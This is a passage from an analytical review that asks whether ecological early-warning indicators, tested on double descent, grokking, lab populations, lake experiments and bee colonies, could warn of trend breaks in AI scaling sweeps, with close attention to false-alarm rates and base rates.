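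Small measurement errors also move the predicted peak a lot at this distance. If the measured excess error at p = 200 is 5% too high, the predicted peak moves from 999 to about 750, and if it is 5% too low, the peak moves to about 1,650. Even a perfect line is valid only up to the peak. Beyond it, the formula gives a negative error, which is impossible, so showing that the error falls again requires a different formula.

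Recovery times have the same limitation. Between p = 100 and p = 200, the halving time rises from 1.5 to 2.3. Without a formula, a developer could not tell whether recovery times would level off, as they do before some smooth changes, or keep rising until recovery stopped.

### What the seed changes

The spread between seeds depends on what the seed controls. Suppose it sets only the initial weights, and every run uses the same 1,000 examples. Below p = n there is one best set of weights, and every run that trains for long enough reaches it, so the spread is zero at both p = 100 and p = 900. Above p = n, the training data leave some directions unconstrained, and the weights never move along them. Li and Goldenfeld calculate that a fraction (p − n)/p of an initial disturbance then lasts forever, which is 9% at p = 1,100 and half at p = 2,000. In this case the spread between seeds appears only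 after the threshold, so it gives no warning.

A developer can get a signal earlier in two ways. One is to stop every run after the same limited time. After 50 time units, about 1% of a disturbance in the slowest direction remains at p = 500, but 88% remains at p = 900, so runs with different initial weights still differ visibly at p = 900. The other is to give each replicate a fresh sample of training examples. The variance of the replicates' predictions then equals the excess error for p below n − 1. This variance adds no new information about the trend, but it separates the excess error from the noise even when the noise level is unknown.

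Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, found that the outputs of neural-network image classifiers with different initial weights spread apart near a similar threshold. However, their analysis approaches the threshold from larger models, while a sweep approaches it from smaller ones.

### How far the example extends

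Kuzborskij and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small neural networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. The test error peaked modestly when the hidden layer had about 1,000 units, and the smallest eigenvalue of that layer's activations dipped near the same width. The dip persisted throughout training. They conjecture that the two are also linked in deeper networks, where the arrangement of the layers also affects the eigenvalue.

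No general formula gives the peak's location in such networks. According to *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), the location depends on the scale of the initial weights, and the peak tends to come at fewer parameters when the task is easier to learn. *Multiple Descent* (2020) proves that the error can have several peaks even in linear regression, so a developer who has passed one can't assume it was the last.

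Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) found in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that stopping training early removes the peak. In linear regression, the right amount of regularisation also removes it. Advani and Saxe point out that a model can't overfit in this way if it uses each example only once. Language models often train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they are closer to that case than to the regression example. Double descent is therefore useful mainly as proof that a reversal can come with a warning, since the reversals that worry language-model developers may work quite differently.

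### Finite-size tests of grokking

Researchers have also compared grokking to a phase transition. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples while doing badly on new ones, then much later in training its performance on new examples suddenly improves. The standard task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers, divides by a fixed prime and gives the remainder.

A steep curve doesn't prove that a system has a true threshold. Physicists define a phase transition by what happens as a system becomes infinitely large, because any finite system changes smoothly. To test for one, they compare systems of several sizes. If there is a phase transition, the change gets sharper in larger systems and the fluctuations at the threshold keep growing, whereas in a smooth crossover the curve stays rounded and the fluctuations level off.

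In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to modular addition. Their control parameter was the fraction of all possible questions used for training, and their measure of size was the prime, which determines the number of possible questions. This ranged from 2,809 for the smallest prime, 53, to 157,609 for the largest, 397. They first tested 13 primes from 53 to 251 at ten training fractions, then six primes from 149 to 397 at eleven fractions close to the suspected threshold. They ran each combination of prime and fraction with 50 seeds.

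They measured the network's state by how far its internal activity on unseen questions was concentrated in its five strongest patterns. This concentration rose more sharply with the training fraction for larger primes. They also computed a statistic that describes the shape of the distribution across seeds. If there is a true threshold, the statistic's curves for different sizes should all cross at that point. The crossings clustered around a training fraction of 0.39 in the first set of runs and more tightly around 0.42 in the second.

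The main test against a smooth crossover used the variance between seeds. For each prime, Bi and colleagues took the peak variance over all training fractions, then checked whether these peaks kept growing with the prime or levelled off. They compared a power law with a simple saturating curve, each with two adjustable parameters, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The power law was better by 11.4 in the first set and 16.8 in the second. This is strong evidence against this saturating curve, but they note that they did not test every form of crossover. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, so a curve that levels off later could still look like a power law over this range.

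The network never changed size, which is the more serious limitation for a sweep. Bi and colleagues deliberately did not vary parameter count, because they wanted to enlarge one task while holding the learning system fixed. Their results show that the spread between seeds can mark a threshold in the amount of training data, which is also a kind of scale, but they don't show that it can mark one in model size.

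*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) tested eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters. However, the task had only four examples, used for both training and testing, so those runs could not show delayed generalisation. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, during training, the variance between 30 runs peaked at epoch 118, before the steepest rise in test accuracy at epoch 145. All 30 runs grokked, so the experiment could not have produced a false alarm.

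### Why the type of transition matters

Physicists distinguish two main types of phase transition. In a second-order transition, the state changes continuously, but the system becomes extremely sensitive at the threshold. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the state changes abruptly.

Bi and colleagues could not determine whether grokking is a continuous or a first-order transition. Their first set of runs was weak evidence for a continuous transition. In the second set, the distribution across seeds at the two largest primes developed a feature typical of first-order transitions. But a first-order transition should also produce a bimodal distribution near the threshold, and they found only one cluster.

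Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) derives a jump, while Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solve two simple models in which the transition is second-order (continuous). Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. In their own network, random variation between batches eventually carries the weights over a barrier, and the logarithm of the waiting time rises in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Like the chance population collapses that Boettiger and Hastings simulated, this kind of jump can happen without a prior change in the recovery rate.

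The distinction between first-order and second-order transitions matters for warnings because only second-order transitions involve slowing down. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (Hagstrom and Levin, 2021) explains the difference using a landscape with two valleys. At a first-order transition, the second valley becomes deeper than the first, but the first keeps its shape, so there is no slowing down to detect.

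However, a system can stay trapped in the first valley long after the second has become deeper, just as diamond does not turn into graphite at room temperature even though graphite is more stable. If conditions keep changing, the system eventually reaches a fold, which physicists call a spinodal, and slowing down does occur before this point.

Knowing that a transition is first-order therefore does not settle whether slowing down precedes it. In *Entropy Collapse*, Truong and Truong (2025) study models trained repeatedly on their own output, which can abruptly lose their diversity. Their equations imply that recovery from small disturbances slows before this happens, although they argue that a first-order transition rules this out. In their main example, a small disturbance is multiplied by 0.997α each round, where α measures how strongly each round favours the most common outputs. The disturbance's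 half-life rises from about 6 rounds at α = 0.9 to 231 at α = 1, just below the threshold of 1.003.

Simulations also suggest that some first-order transitions have detectable warning signs. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), neural networks learned to recognise approaching transitions in a simulated magnet, and those trained on first-order transitions did about as well as those trained on second-order ones. The signs may come from systems that were trapped in their old state before they jumped to a new one.

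A model in a sweep is less likely to be trapped in this way, because it starts from random weights rather than from the solution that the next smaller model found. If two solutions exist, each run settles in whichever one training reaches first. The usual outcome could switch from one solution to the other between two sizes while both remain stable, and a trained model at either size would recover from a nudge at a normal rate. In that case, the more promising warning sign is a few replicates reaching the new solution at a size where most still reach the old one.

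## Controlled experiments on living populations and lakes

The strongest evidence for the ecologists' indicators comes from experiments in which researchers pushed a population or a lake towards a sudden change. One experiment, on yeast, has almost the same design as a sweep of model sizes with several replicates at each.

### Yeast at fixed death rates

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast in a sucrose solution. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell benefits from sugar that its neighbours have digested. Growth per cell was about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh solution. The control parameter was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, for example, they moved one cell in 750, so a higher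 factor acts like a higher death rate.

To find the tipping point, the researchers started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors and observed which survived. At a factor of 250, the populations always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, populations survived only if they started above a critical density. As the factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density increased, until the two met and every population collapsed. This is a fold like the one in the worked example, with the stable density as the valley floor and the critical density as the hilltop.

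The researchers then let populations settle at the stable density for each dilution factor and followed at least 46 replicates for five days. Closer to the fold, the standard deviation across replicates more than doubled. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold because the average density also fell. The autocorrelation time, which measures how long a deviation lasts, rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness showed no systematic change, and simulations suggested that there were too few replicates to detect one.

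The researchers also added salt to some stable populations for one day. Those with low dilution factors recovered, but those with higher ones died out.

In a sweep, the counterparts of these measurements are the spread across seeds at one model size and the time a trained model takes to recover from a small disturbance. But in the yeast, the warning signs appeared only fairly close to the fold. The spread began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000 and the autocorrelation time above 1,200, while populations could still survive at 1,600. Each model in Microsoft's scaling ladder is about twice the size of the one before. If warning signs of a trend break appeared over a similarly narrow range of model sizes, perhaps one model in the ladder would fall inside it.

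### Water fleas and cyanobacteria

In the other two well-known laboratory studies, conditions worsened over time, as they would in a lake. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, gradually reduced the food of some populations of water fleas (*Daphnia*) and kept others as controls. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching transition as early as 110 days (about eight generations) beforehand. Two indices that combined indicators improved the predictions.

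The reference populations were important because the *Daphnia* populations were still going through temporary changes when the food began to run short, and these changes obscured the warning in an analysis of the deteriorating populations alone. A training run poses a similar problem, because many statistics change rapidly early in training whether or not anything unusual happens later.

Dai and colleagues argue that the *Daphnia* populations probably shrank smoothly to zero, without the sudden collapse that a fold produces. If so, the experiment supports the link between slow recovery and a loss of stability, but the slowing came before a milder threshold than a fold.

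*Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (Veraart, Faassen et al., 2012) directly measured how quickly a population recovers from small disturbances. The researchers grew cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, under light strong enough to inhibit their growth. Cells in a dense population shade one another. If the population thins, each cell gets more light and grows even less, so the whole population collapses above a critical light level. As the light approached this level, the population took longer to recover from a disturbance, and the autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations rose.

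Veraart and colleagues concluded that chance fluctuations make it impossible to predict when a collapse will happen, but that the indicators might rank systems from resilient to fragile. A ranking alone could help a developer who tracks 100 tasks but can run extra tests on only ten.

However, unlike Dai and colleagues in their work on yeast, neither team located the tipping point by experiment. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, a later study of light-stressed cyanobacteria, shows why such a test matters. The cells adapted to the bright light and avoided the extinction that theory had predicted, so a forecast of collapse would have been a false alarm.

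### Adding predators to a lake

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan were a single hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike divided them. Ecologists have experimented on the pair ever since, usually altering Peter Lake and leaving Paul Lake alone.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, set out to change which fish dominated one of these lakes. It began with many small plankton-eating fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in 2008 and another 30 in 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had nearly 1,300 young bass. The small fish became scarcer, and larger zooplankton, which graze on algae, became more common. By August 2010 the lake resembled its neighbour in its numbers of small fish and amounts of zooplankton and algae.

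The researchers sampled both lakes daily for three summers, and floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, a measure of algae, every five minutes. The team computed the indicators from the previous 28 daily values, slightly fewer than Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend. For most of 2009 and early 2010, the variance was higher in the manipulated lake than in the reference lake. The autocorrelation was close to one for about five weeks in the summer of 2009 and again until late July 2010. Carpenter and colleagues describe this as a warning more than a year before the transition was complete.

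That lead time is measured to the end of the transition. The researchers write that the warnings appeared while the transition was underway. If lead time is instead measured to the start of the food web's reorganisation, the indicators may have given no advance notice. They were still useful, since a manager might have had time to remove the bass, but the experiment did not test whether removing them would have worked.

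The reference lake had the same weather and the same sampling methods but showed no such signals, so a hot summer or a faulty procedure is an unlikely explanation. However, adult bass already dominated the reference lake, which was the state the researchers were pushing the manipulated lake towards, so the comparison cannot show what the manipulated lake would have done if left alone. Earlier records provide some evidence on this, because chlorophyll had varied slightly less in the manipulated lake than in the reference lake during the three years before the experiment.

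### Stopping a bloom after an alarm

In 2015 a team led by Michael Pace added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day from 1 June to cause an algal bloom, while sensors in Peter Lake and a second lake took measurements every five minutes (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, *Time scale of resilience loss*, 2019). The team stopped adding nutrients on 29 June because the indicators had given a warning.

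The University of Virginia reports in *Scientists develop early warning system* that algae growth in Peter Lake quickly declined and conditions became similar to those in the unenriched lake. A third lake, which the team continued to fertilise, had a large bloom. The warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

This experiment is much closer to how a developer would use an alarm, because the team set the limits beforehand and acted when Peter Lake exceeded them. But algae that depend on added nutrients would probably decline whenever the additions stopped, so the reversal is mainly evidence that the alarm came early enough to act on. The evidence that the lake would otherwise have had a large bloom comes from one other lake, which may have differed in ways that affect the comparison.

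*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six more cases in which researchers fertilised a lake for a season. They tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen, and counted a warning when an indicator departed far enough from its value in the reference lake. Five of the six cases led to a bloom, and in all but one instance at least one indicator produced a warning before the algae peaked. The later journal article, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole-lake experiments* (2018), reports that the warnings came between 1 and 57 days ahead. One day allows little more than notifying swimmers, while 57 days is enough time to find and cut off a source of nutrients.

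Many alarms also preceded large blooms, but only a few preceded weak ones, according to Pace (2017) in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*. This suits lake managers, because the blooms most likely to be missed do the least harm. It could suit AI developers less well, since a small drop in a score can matter a great deal if the task is, for example, refusing to help with a cyberattack.

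### Which indicators held up

A further experiment in the same programme produced less consistent results. In *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, Buelo, Pace and colleagues (2022) fertilised a lake to cause an algal bloom and compared indicators computed over time with indicators computed across many points on the lake's surface. Standard deviation over time gave advance warning of the bloom in most of the variables they measured. Autocorrelation over time and the two spatial indicators gave little or no warning.

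The indicators that failed here had done better in earlier studies. Batt and colleagues found that the difference in autocorrelation between Peter Lake and Paul Lake rose sharply in the 2015 experiment. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, detected spatial signals before a bloom but none in an unenriched reference lake. An indicator that worked in one fertilised lake therefore can't be relied on in another, even when the investigators, methods and type of event are much the same.

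The standard deviation may have succeeded for a reason unrelated to slow recovery. Fertiliser increases the amount of algae and probably the size of its fluctuations too, which would raise the standard deviation but not the autocorrelation. Some alarms may therefore have been a response to the fertiliser itself. They would still be useful to someone worried about blooms, but poor evidence that the lake was losing stability. Benchmark scores have a similar problem. On a test of independent yes-or-no questions, chance variation is greatest when a model gets half of them right, so the spread between replicates can grow just because the average score is moving towards 50%.

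### Why these experiments were favourable cases

Carpenter and colleagues say their bass experiment created ideal conditions for detecting warnings because they changed the lake slowly compared with both the plankton's response and the rate of sampling, and because they had a reference lake. The University of Wisconsin–Madison notes in *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

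Measurement frequency may matter less than it seems. When Batt and colleagues analysed the five-minute chlorophyll data at longer time scales, the autocorrelation changed in much the same way. This is encouraging for developers who save checkpoints only occasionally, but the researchers still observed the lake throughout the period of interest. A sweep of eight model sizes has only eight points along its control parameter, however often the developer measures each model.

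The researchers had also run similar experiments in their lakes before, and a model calibrated to the manipulated lake had predicted that the indicators would change after the first bass arrived. They therefore knew which variables to measure and when. Spears (2017) objects that many assessments of lakes depend on an assumed form of regime shift, and that faith in this assumption may be misplaced. By contrast, AI developers rarely know which behaviour will change, let alone the mechanism.

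Developers can more easily adopt a reference system. If replicate models' scores scatter more widely on one task, a developer could test the same models on a second task whose trend is known to be steady. If the scatter grows on both tasks, the cause is probably something like poorly chosen training settings. For changes within a single training run, Howe's runs in which copying could not develop serve as the same kind of reference.

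Even with a good reference, experimenters who fertilise a lake expect a bloom, and in the six cases they were nearly always right. These experiments can show that an indicator rises before a bloom, but not how reliable an alarm is in a lake that nobody has fertilised. Buelo and colleagues partly addressed this by combining their data with data from earlier years, including some without added nutrients. For the standard deviation, alarms were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when the researchers were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they were not. For autocorrelation, no variable had a higher rate of true alarms than of false ones.

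At those ratios, about 22% to 48% of alarms based on the standard deviation would be correct if lakes were heading for a bloom 10% of the time. That share would fall to about 2% to 8% if lakes were heading for a bloom 1% of the time.

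## How the indicators perform on long ecological records

Monitoring records are a harder test than the lake experiments because nobody deliberately pushed the lakes and seas they cover towards a threshold. Many of the recorded populations never changed abruptly, so a study that includes them can count false alarms as well as correct warnings. An AI developer similarly tracks many tasks without knowing which trends, if any, are about to reverse.

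### Nine lakes, with and without transitions

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) compares five methods on plankton counts from nine lakes with long monitoring records. It treats the phytoplankton (mostly algae) and zooplankton in each lake as separate groups, for 18 in total.

The first step was to decide which plankton groups had gone through a critical transition. A group had to meet three conditions. Its total density had to jump at some point in time. Its density also had to jump when plotted against a single score for water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, so that a small change in conditions went with a large change in plankton. Finally, its densities had to be bimodal, as expected of a system with two stable states. Only four of the 18 groups met all three conditions: the phytoplankton in Lake Kinneret and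 Lake Washington, and the zooplankton in Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona.

Several other groups jumped but did not meet the remaining conditions. For example, earlier research had identified a regime shift in Lake Mendota, but neither of the lake's groups met all the conditions. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess, since a steep but reversible response can produce almost the same record as a fold. If some of the labels are wrong, even a perfect indicator would appear to make mistakes.

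They then split the groups into individual genera and tested whether the data for each genus gave warning of a shift in its group. This produced 44 transitioning series and 242 non-transitioning ones. A genus counted as transitioning if its group shifted, even if the genus itself took no part, so methods that examine one genus at a time probably scored fewer hits. They cut off each record before the transition. For lakes with no shift, they used the first 85% of the record, so that the rest showed what happened next. The final records covered between 9 and 30 years.

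Two of the methods compute indicators such as variance and autocorrelation for one genus at a time. The rolling-window method follows the standard procedure, with a window of half the record, and raises an alarm if the indicator's upward trend is stronger than in 95% of randomly shuffled copies of the data. The expanding-window method adds one observation at a time and raises an alarm when the indicator stays more than two standard deviations above its own running average for at least two observations. Two more methods apply the same windows to all the genera in a group together. The fifth method, EWSNet, is a neural network trained on simulated systems with and without critical transitions.

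When O'Brien and colleagues pooled the results over lakes and indicators, the expanding window on several genera did best. They estimated its chance of classifying a series correctly at 0.59 on monthly data (95% credible interval 0.38 to 0.77) and 0.71 on yearly averages (0.47 to 0.87). Both intervals include 0.5, the score for guessing. The rolling window on single genera, the classic procedure, scored only 0.29 on yearly data (0.14 to 0.51). EWSNet scored about 0.41 on both monthly and yearly data.

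These averages are hard to interpret by themselves, because a rule that never raised an alarm would classify 242 of the 286 series (85%) correctly and still be useless. The statistical model's estimates are not directly comparable with this figure, since they adjust for the lake and the type of series. Counting hits and false alarms separately is more informative.

### What an alarm is worth when shifts are rare

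O'Brien and colleagues ran two versions of EWSNet, one of which first rescales every series to run from 1 to 2, a routine step in data preparation. On monthly data, the unscaled version raised an alarm for most series, flagging 92% of those with a transition and 80% of those without one. The scaled version rarely raised an alarm, flagging 12% of the series with a transition and 23% of those without one.

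The table below also includes eigenMAF, the indicator with the best all-round results in the study. It is based on the combination of genera that varies most persistently over time. The last column is calculated by assuming that 10% of all series will shift.

| Method | Data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness | Chance of a shift after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 11% |
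| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 0.88 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 9% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 0.12 | 0.23 | −0.11 | 5% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 23% |
| eigenMAF | Monthly | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 12% |
| eigenMAF | Yearly | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 14% |

If 100 of 1,000 series will shift, the unscaled classifier raises an alarm on 92 of them and on 720 of the other 900. Only 92 of its 812 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the chance of a shift from 10% to the roughly 11% given above. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 8 of the 188 series without one go on to shift, or about 4%, but fewer than one series in five has no alarm.

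The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before an alarm, the odds of a shift are 1 to 9. An alarm multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.92/0.80, or 1.15. To raise the chance of a shift to 50%, the hit rate would have to be nine times the false-alarm rate. The classifier wouldn't be much more useful if shifts were common. If half of all series were going to shift, an alarm would raise the chance from 50% to about 53%.

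The best figure in the last column, 23%, is for a classifier that misses 92% of transitions. That figure also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate of 0.03, and would fall to 13% if the true rate were 0.06. The rates for eigenMAF are especially uncertain because it produces only one result per group, and only four groups had transitions.

EWSNet's developers recommend fine-tuning it on data that resemble the target system. O'Brien and colleagues did not, because they wanted to test it as a general tool. They point out that anyone who can model a lake realistically enough to generate such data might learn more from that model than from EWSNet.

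A base rate of 10% is reasonable for lakes. In *Regime shifts, trends, and variability of lake productivity at a global scale*, Gilarranz, Narwani and colleagues (2022) used satellite images from 2002 to 2012 to track 1,015 large lakes. Average productivity changed abruptly in 28% of them. In 12.8% of all the lakes, or slightly less than half of those that shifted, the variance had also risen beforehand, and the researchers called these cases candidate tipping points. Because they used the rise in variance to decide which shifts might be tipping points, they could not have identified a tipping point without a warning, so the study does not test the indicator.

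### Turning points in 126 records

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, looked for turning points, a broader class of event than folds. Their 126 records covered 55 kinds of organism, from plankton to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea, and averaged 39 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each record and marked a turning point wherever the trend changed between rising, falling and flat. Turning points resemble trend breaks in a scaling curve more closely than folds do because, like trend breaks, they don't require a second stable state.

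Burthe and colleagues found 81 turning points across 35 of the records. They counted a turning point as a hit if the indicator had changed significantly in the ten years before it, and excluded cases too close to the start or end of a record to judge. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages for misses and false alarms.

| Indicator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Share of alarms that were correct |
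|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 16 | 64 | 90 | 20% | 15% |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 19 | 61 | 72 | 24% | 21% |

Ten years is a long window, so some of the hits are probably coincidences. To check, Burthe and colleagues placed turning points at random and tested whether the real ones followed the indicators at more consistent intervals than the random ones did. Only two of the 35 records passed, about as many as would pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level. One was a pike population in Windermere whose variance changed 11 years before its turning point, too early to count as a hit in the table.

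The number of false alarms may be somewhat inflated. Burthe and colleagues counted both the start and the end of a rise in an indicator as a warning, so one long rise could produce two false alarms. They also computed the indicators from the raw records, where a trend can produce a warning by itself.

### Trends that look like warnings

Jäger and Füllsack showed that the indicators can rise even in simple curves that have no threshold and no stable state to recover to. They took six kinds of growth and six kinds of decay, added random noise to each in two ways, and slid a window of 500 observations along records of 10,000. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation both rose clearly.

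Their quadratic growth curve shows how this happens. It rises from 0 to 1 as the square of the fraction of the record that has passed, and each observation has independent noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.01. A tenth of the way through, the curve climbs by only 0.01 within a window, and the window's standard deviation is 0.0104 and its autocorrelation 0.08. Nine-tenths of the way through, the curve climbs by 0.09 within a window. The standard deviation rises to 0.028 because the values cover a wider range, and the autocorrelation rises to 0.87 because neighbouring values sit close together on the slope.

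A developer could see the same pattern in a series of checkpoints if a test score simply improved faster and faster during training.

Jäger and Füllsack removed every one of these false signals by subtracting the trend, whether they used a straight line within each window, a polynomial over the whole record or a moving average. Rescaling the data removed none of them. They also found that both indicators rise in the raw record of global surface temperature but not after detrending. None of their curves contained a real transition, so they leave open whether detrending also removes genuine warnings.

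O'Brien and colleagues detrended their data, so simple trends are unlikely to explain most of their false alarms. They tried three ways of removing the trend, as well as leaving it in, and combined these with several ways of removing seasonal cycles from the monthly data. For each early-warning method, they kept the combination that classified the transitioning series best. Subtracting a straight line worked best for single genera, and a Gaussian smoother worked best for EWSNet and for several genera together.

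On the monthly data, the best combination raised the estimated success rate by 0.08 to 0.24 compared with the raw data. These gains appear to be in log-odds, the units of the statistical model. If so, the largest gain would raise a method's success rate from about 50% to about 56%.

Choosing the settings this way makes the hit rates look better than they would on a new lake, because the researchers tuned and scored the methods on the same transitions. It may also have raised the false-alarm rates, since settings that produce more alarms tend to catch more transitions. Someone monitoring a new lake would not know which combination of settings to use, and neither would a developer with a new set of checkpoints.

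### Studying only the systems that shifted

Boettiger and Hastings illustrate the prosecutor's fallacy with *People v. Collins*, which the California Supreme Court considered in 1968. A mathematics instructor had testified that the odds of a random person matching the culprit's description were less than 1 in 12 million. But a city of millions could contain several people who match, and the court reversed the decision.

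Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) make the same point about indicators in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Most theoretical work is about the share of shifts that had a warning (92% for unscaled EWSNet on monthly data), but anyone deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know the share of warnings that are followed by a shift (11% in the example above).

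Collecting only records that end in a shift also biases the results, because the indicators often rise before a collapse that happens by chance, as they did in simulations by Boettiger and Hastings. Ending each record when the population was last at its stable level would remove this bias by leaving out the run towards collapse. But nobody knows exactly where that level is in a real record, and it moves if the system really is approaching a threshold.

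*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) examined five lakes that experts already believed had gone through critical transitions. The researchers chose 14 variables that the literature linked to those transitions. Two of the variables had shifted twice, so there were 16 series. They computed four indicators for each series: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones. At least one indicator moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 series, sometimes years before the shift.

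This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four coin tosses will include at least one head 15 times out of 16. Individually, the indicators moved in the expected direction in 36 of 64 cases, or 56%. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five series, about as many as expected if the two were unrelated. Only three of the 64 trends were statistically significant for more than half of the window lengths the researchers tried.

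The lead times are also hard to interpret. Gsell and colleagues repeatedly removed the last year of each record to see how early the warning would have appeared. In 17 cases the expected trend was still present in the shortest record they tested, which covered three years. A warning that has been present since monitoring began gives little indication of when a shift will come. They also had no comparable lakes without a transition, so they could not measure how often the indicators would give false alarms.

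Selection also affects the literature as a whole. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed about two decades of research and found that most early warnings performed well in the majority of case studies. But researchers often test an indicator on a system they already know has tipped, and Jäger and Füllsack note that studies that find no warning are rarely published. A high success rate among published cases is therefore compatible with the poor results that O'Brien and Burthe and their colleagues got when they included uneventful records.

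Selection is one difficulty. Boettiger and Hastings identified another in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), concluding that simple statistics can be unreliable even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

### System knowledge and additional variables

Defenders reply that the indicators give poor results when researchers apply them without understanding the system. Gsell and colleagues argue that people need to know what drives a lake's transitions to choose the right variables to monitor. Burthe and colleagues recommend combining several indicators with data on human pressures such as pollution.

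The whole-lake experiments give this reply some support. The researchers knew which variables to watch, and the ratio of true to false alarms for their best indicator was at least 2.5, compared with 1.15 for unscaled EWSNet on monthly data. However, the fertiliser added to the lakes may itself have caused some of their alarms. Gsell and colleagues also used expert knowledge to choose their lakes and variables, but their indicators did little better than chance.

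O'Brien and colleagues found that using several variables helped only slightly. With an expanding window, combining genera raised the success rate from 0.57 to 0.59 on monthly data and from 0.67 to 0.71 on yearly data. Both gains are tiny compared with the width of the credible intervals.

A 2026 review, *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, nevertheless favours methods that use several variables. It cites an analysis of more than 200 studies in which nearly all the failures had relied only on signs of critical slowing down. This is weak evidence for other methods, because most of the successes probably relied on slowing down too. According to Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, it is the basis of the most widely used warnings.

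*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many variables, the usual signs of slowing down may appear only very close to the threshold, even when the tipping mechanism is the same as in a simple system.

Marten Scheffer, an ecologist who helped to develop the indicators, told the Wageningen magazine Resource (2017) that nobody can predict a shift, because chance plays a part, so his group prefers the term "indicators of resilience". Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes likewise recommend treating the indicators as evidence about resilience, not as predictions of imminent collapse. A useful measure of resilience should still distinguish systems under severe stress from similar ones that are not.

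Proverbio and colleagues tested this on ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed; the other five were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers also analysed three models of bee colonies, all of which predict that as more foraging bees die, a colony recovers more slowly from disturbances before its population shrinks to zero.

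Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that later collapsed, but similar trends appeared in the healthy ones. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for each indicator; a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

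The average temperature did best, but still poorly. Proverbio and colleagues set its alarm threshold where it best separated healthy colonies from collapsed ones in these same data. With the 20-minute readings, the alarm eventually went off in all ten colonies. With daily averages, it went off in all five healthy colonies and in only three of the five that collapsed. A 2025 study had found the daily minimum temperature useful, but here it scored 0.48.

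Ten colonies are too few to rank the indicators confidently. Temperature is also an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, since it stayed steady in several hives while the number of bees fell. Counting the bees might give a better warning, but it requires a trained observer to inspect every comb at night. AI developers can collect measurements more easily, because they can run as many tests as they like on a saved model.

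Developers can also compare the indicators with a simpler predictor, as Proverbio and colleagues did with average temperature. In a sweep, the equivalent predictor is the trend in average scores. A developer who pays for extra replicates to measure the variance in scores needs evidence that the variance predicts a break better than the average does.

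## What climate records show about predicting tipping points

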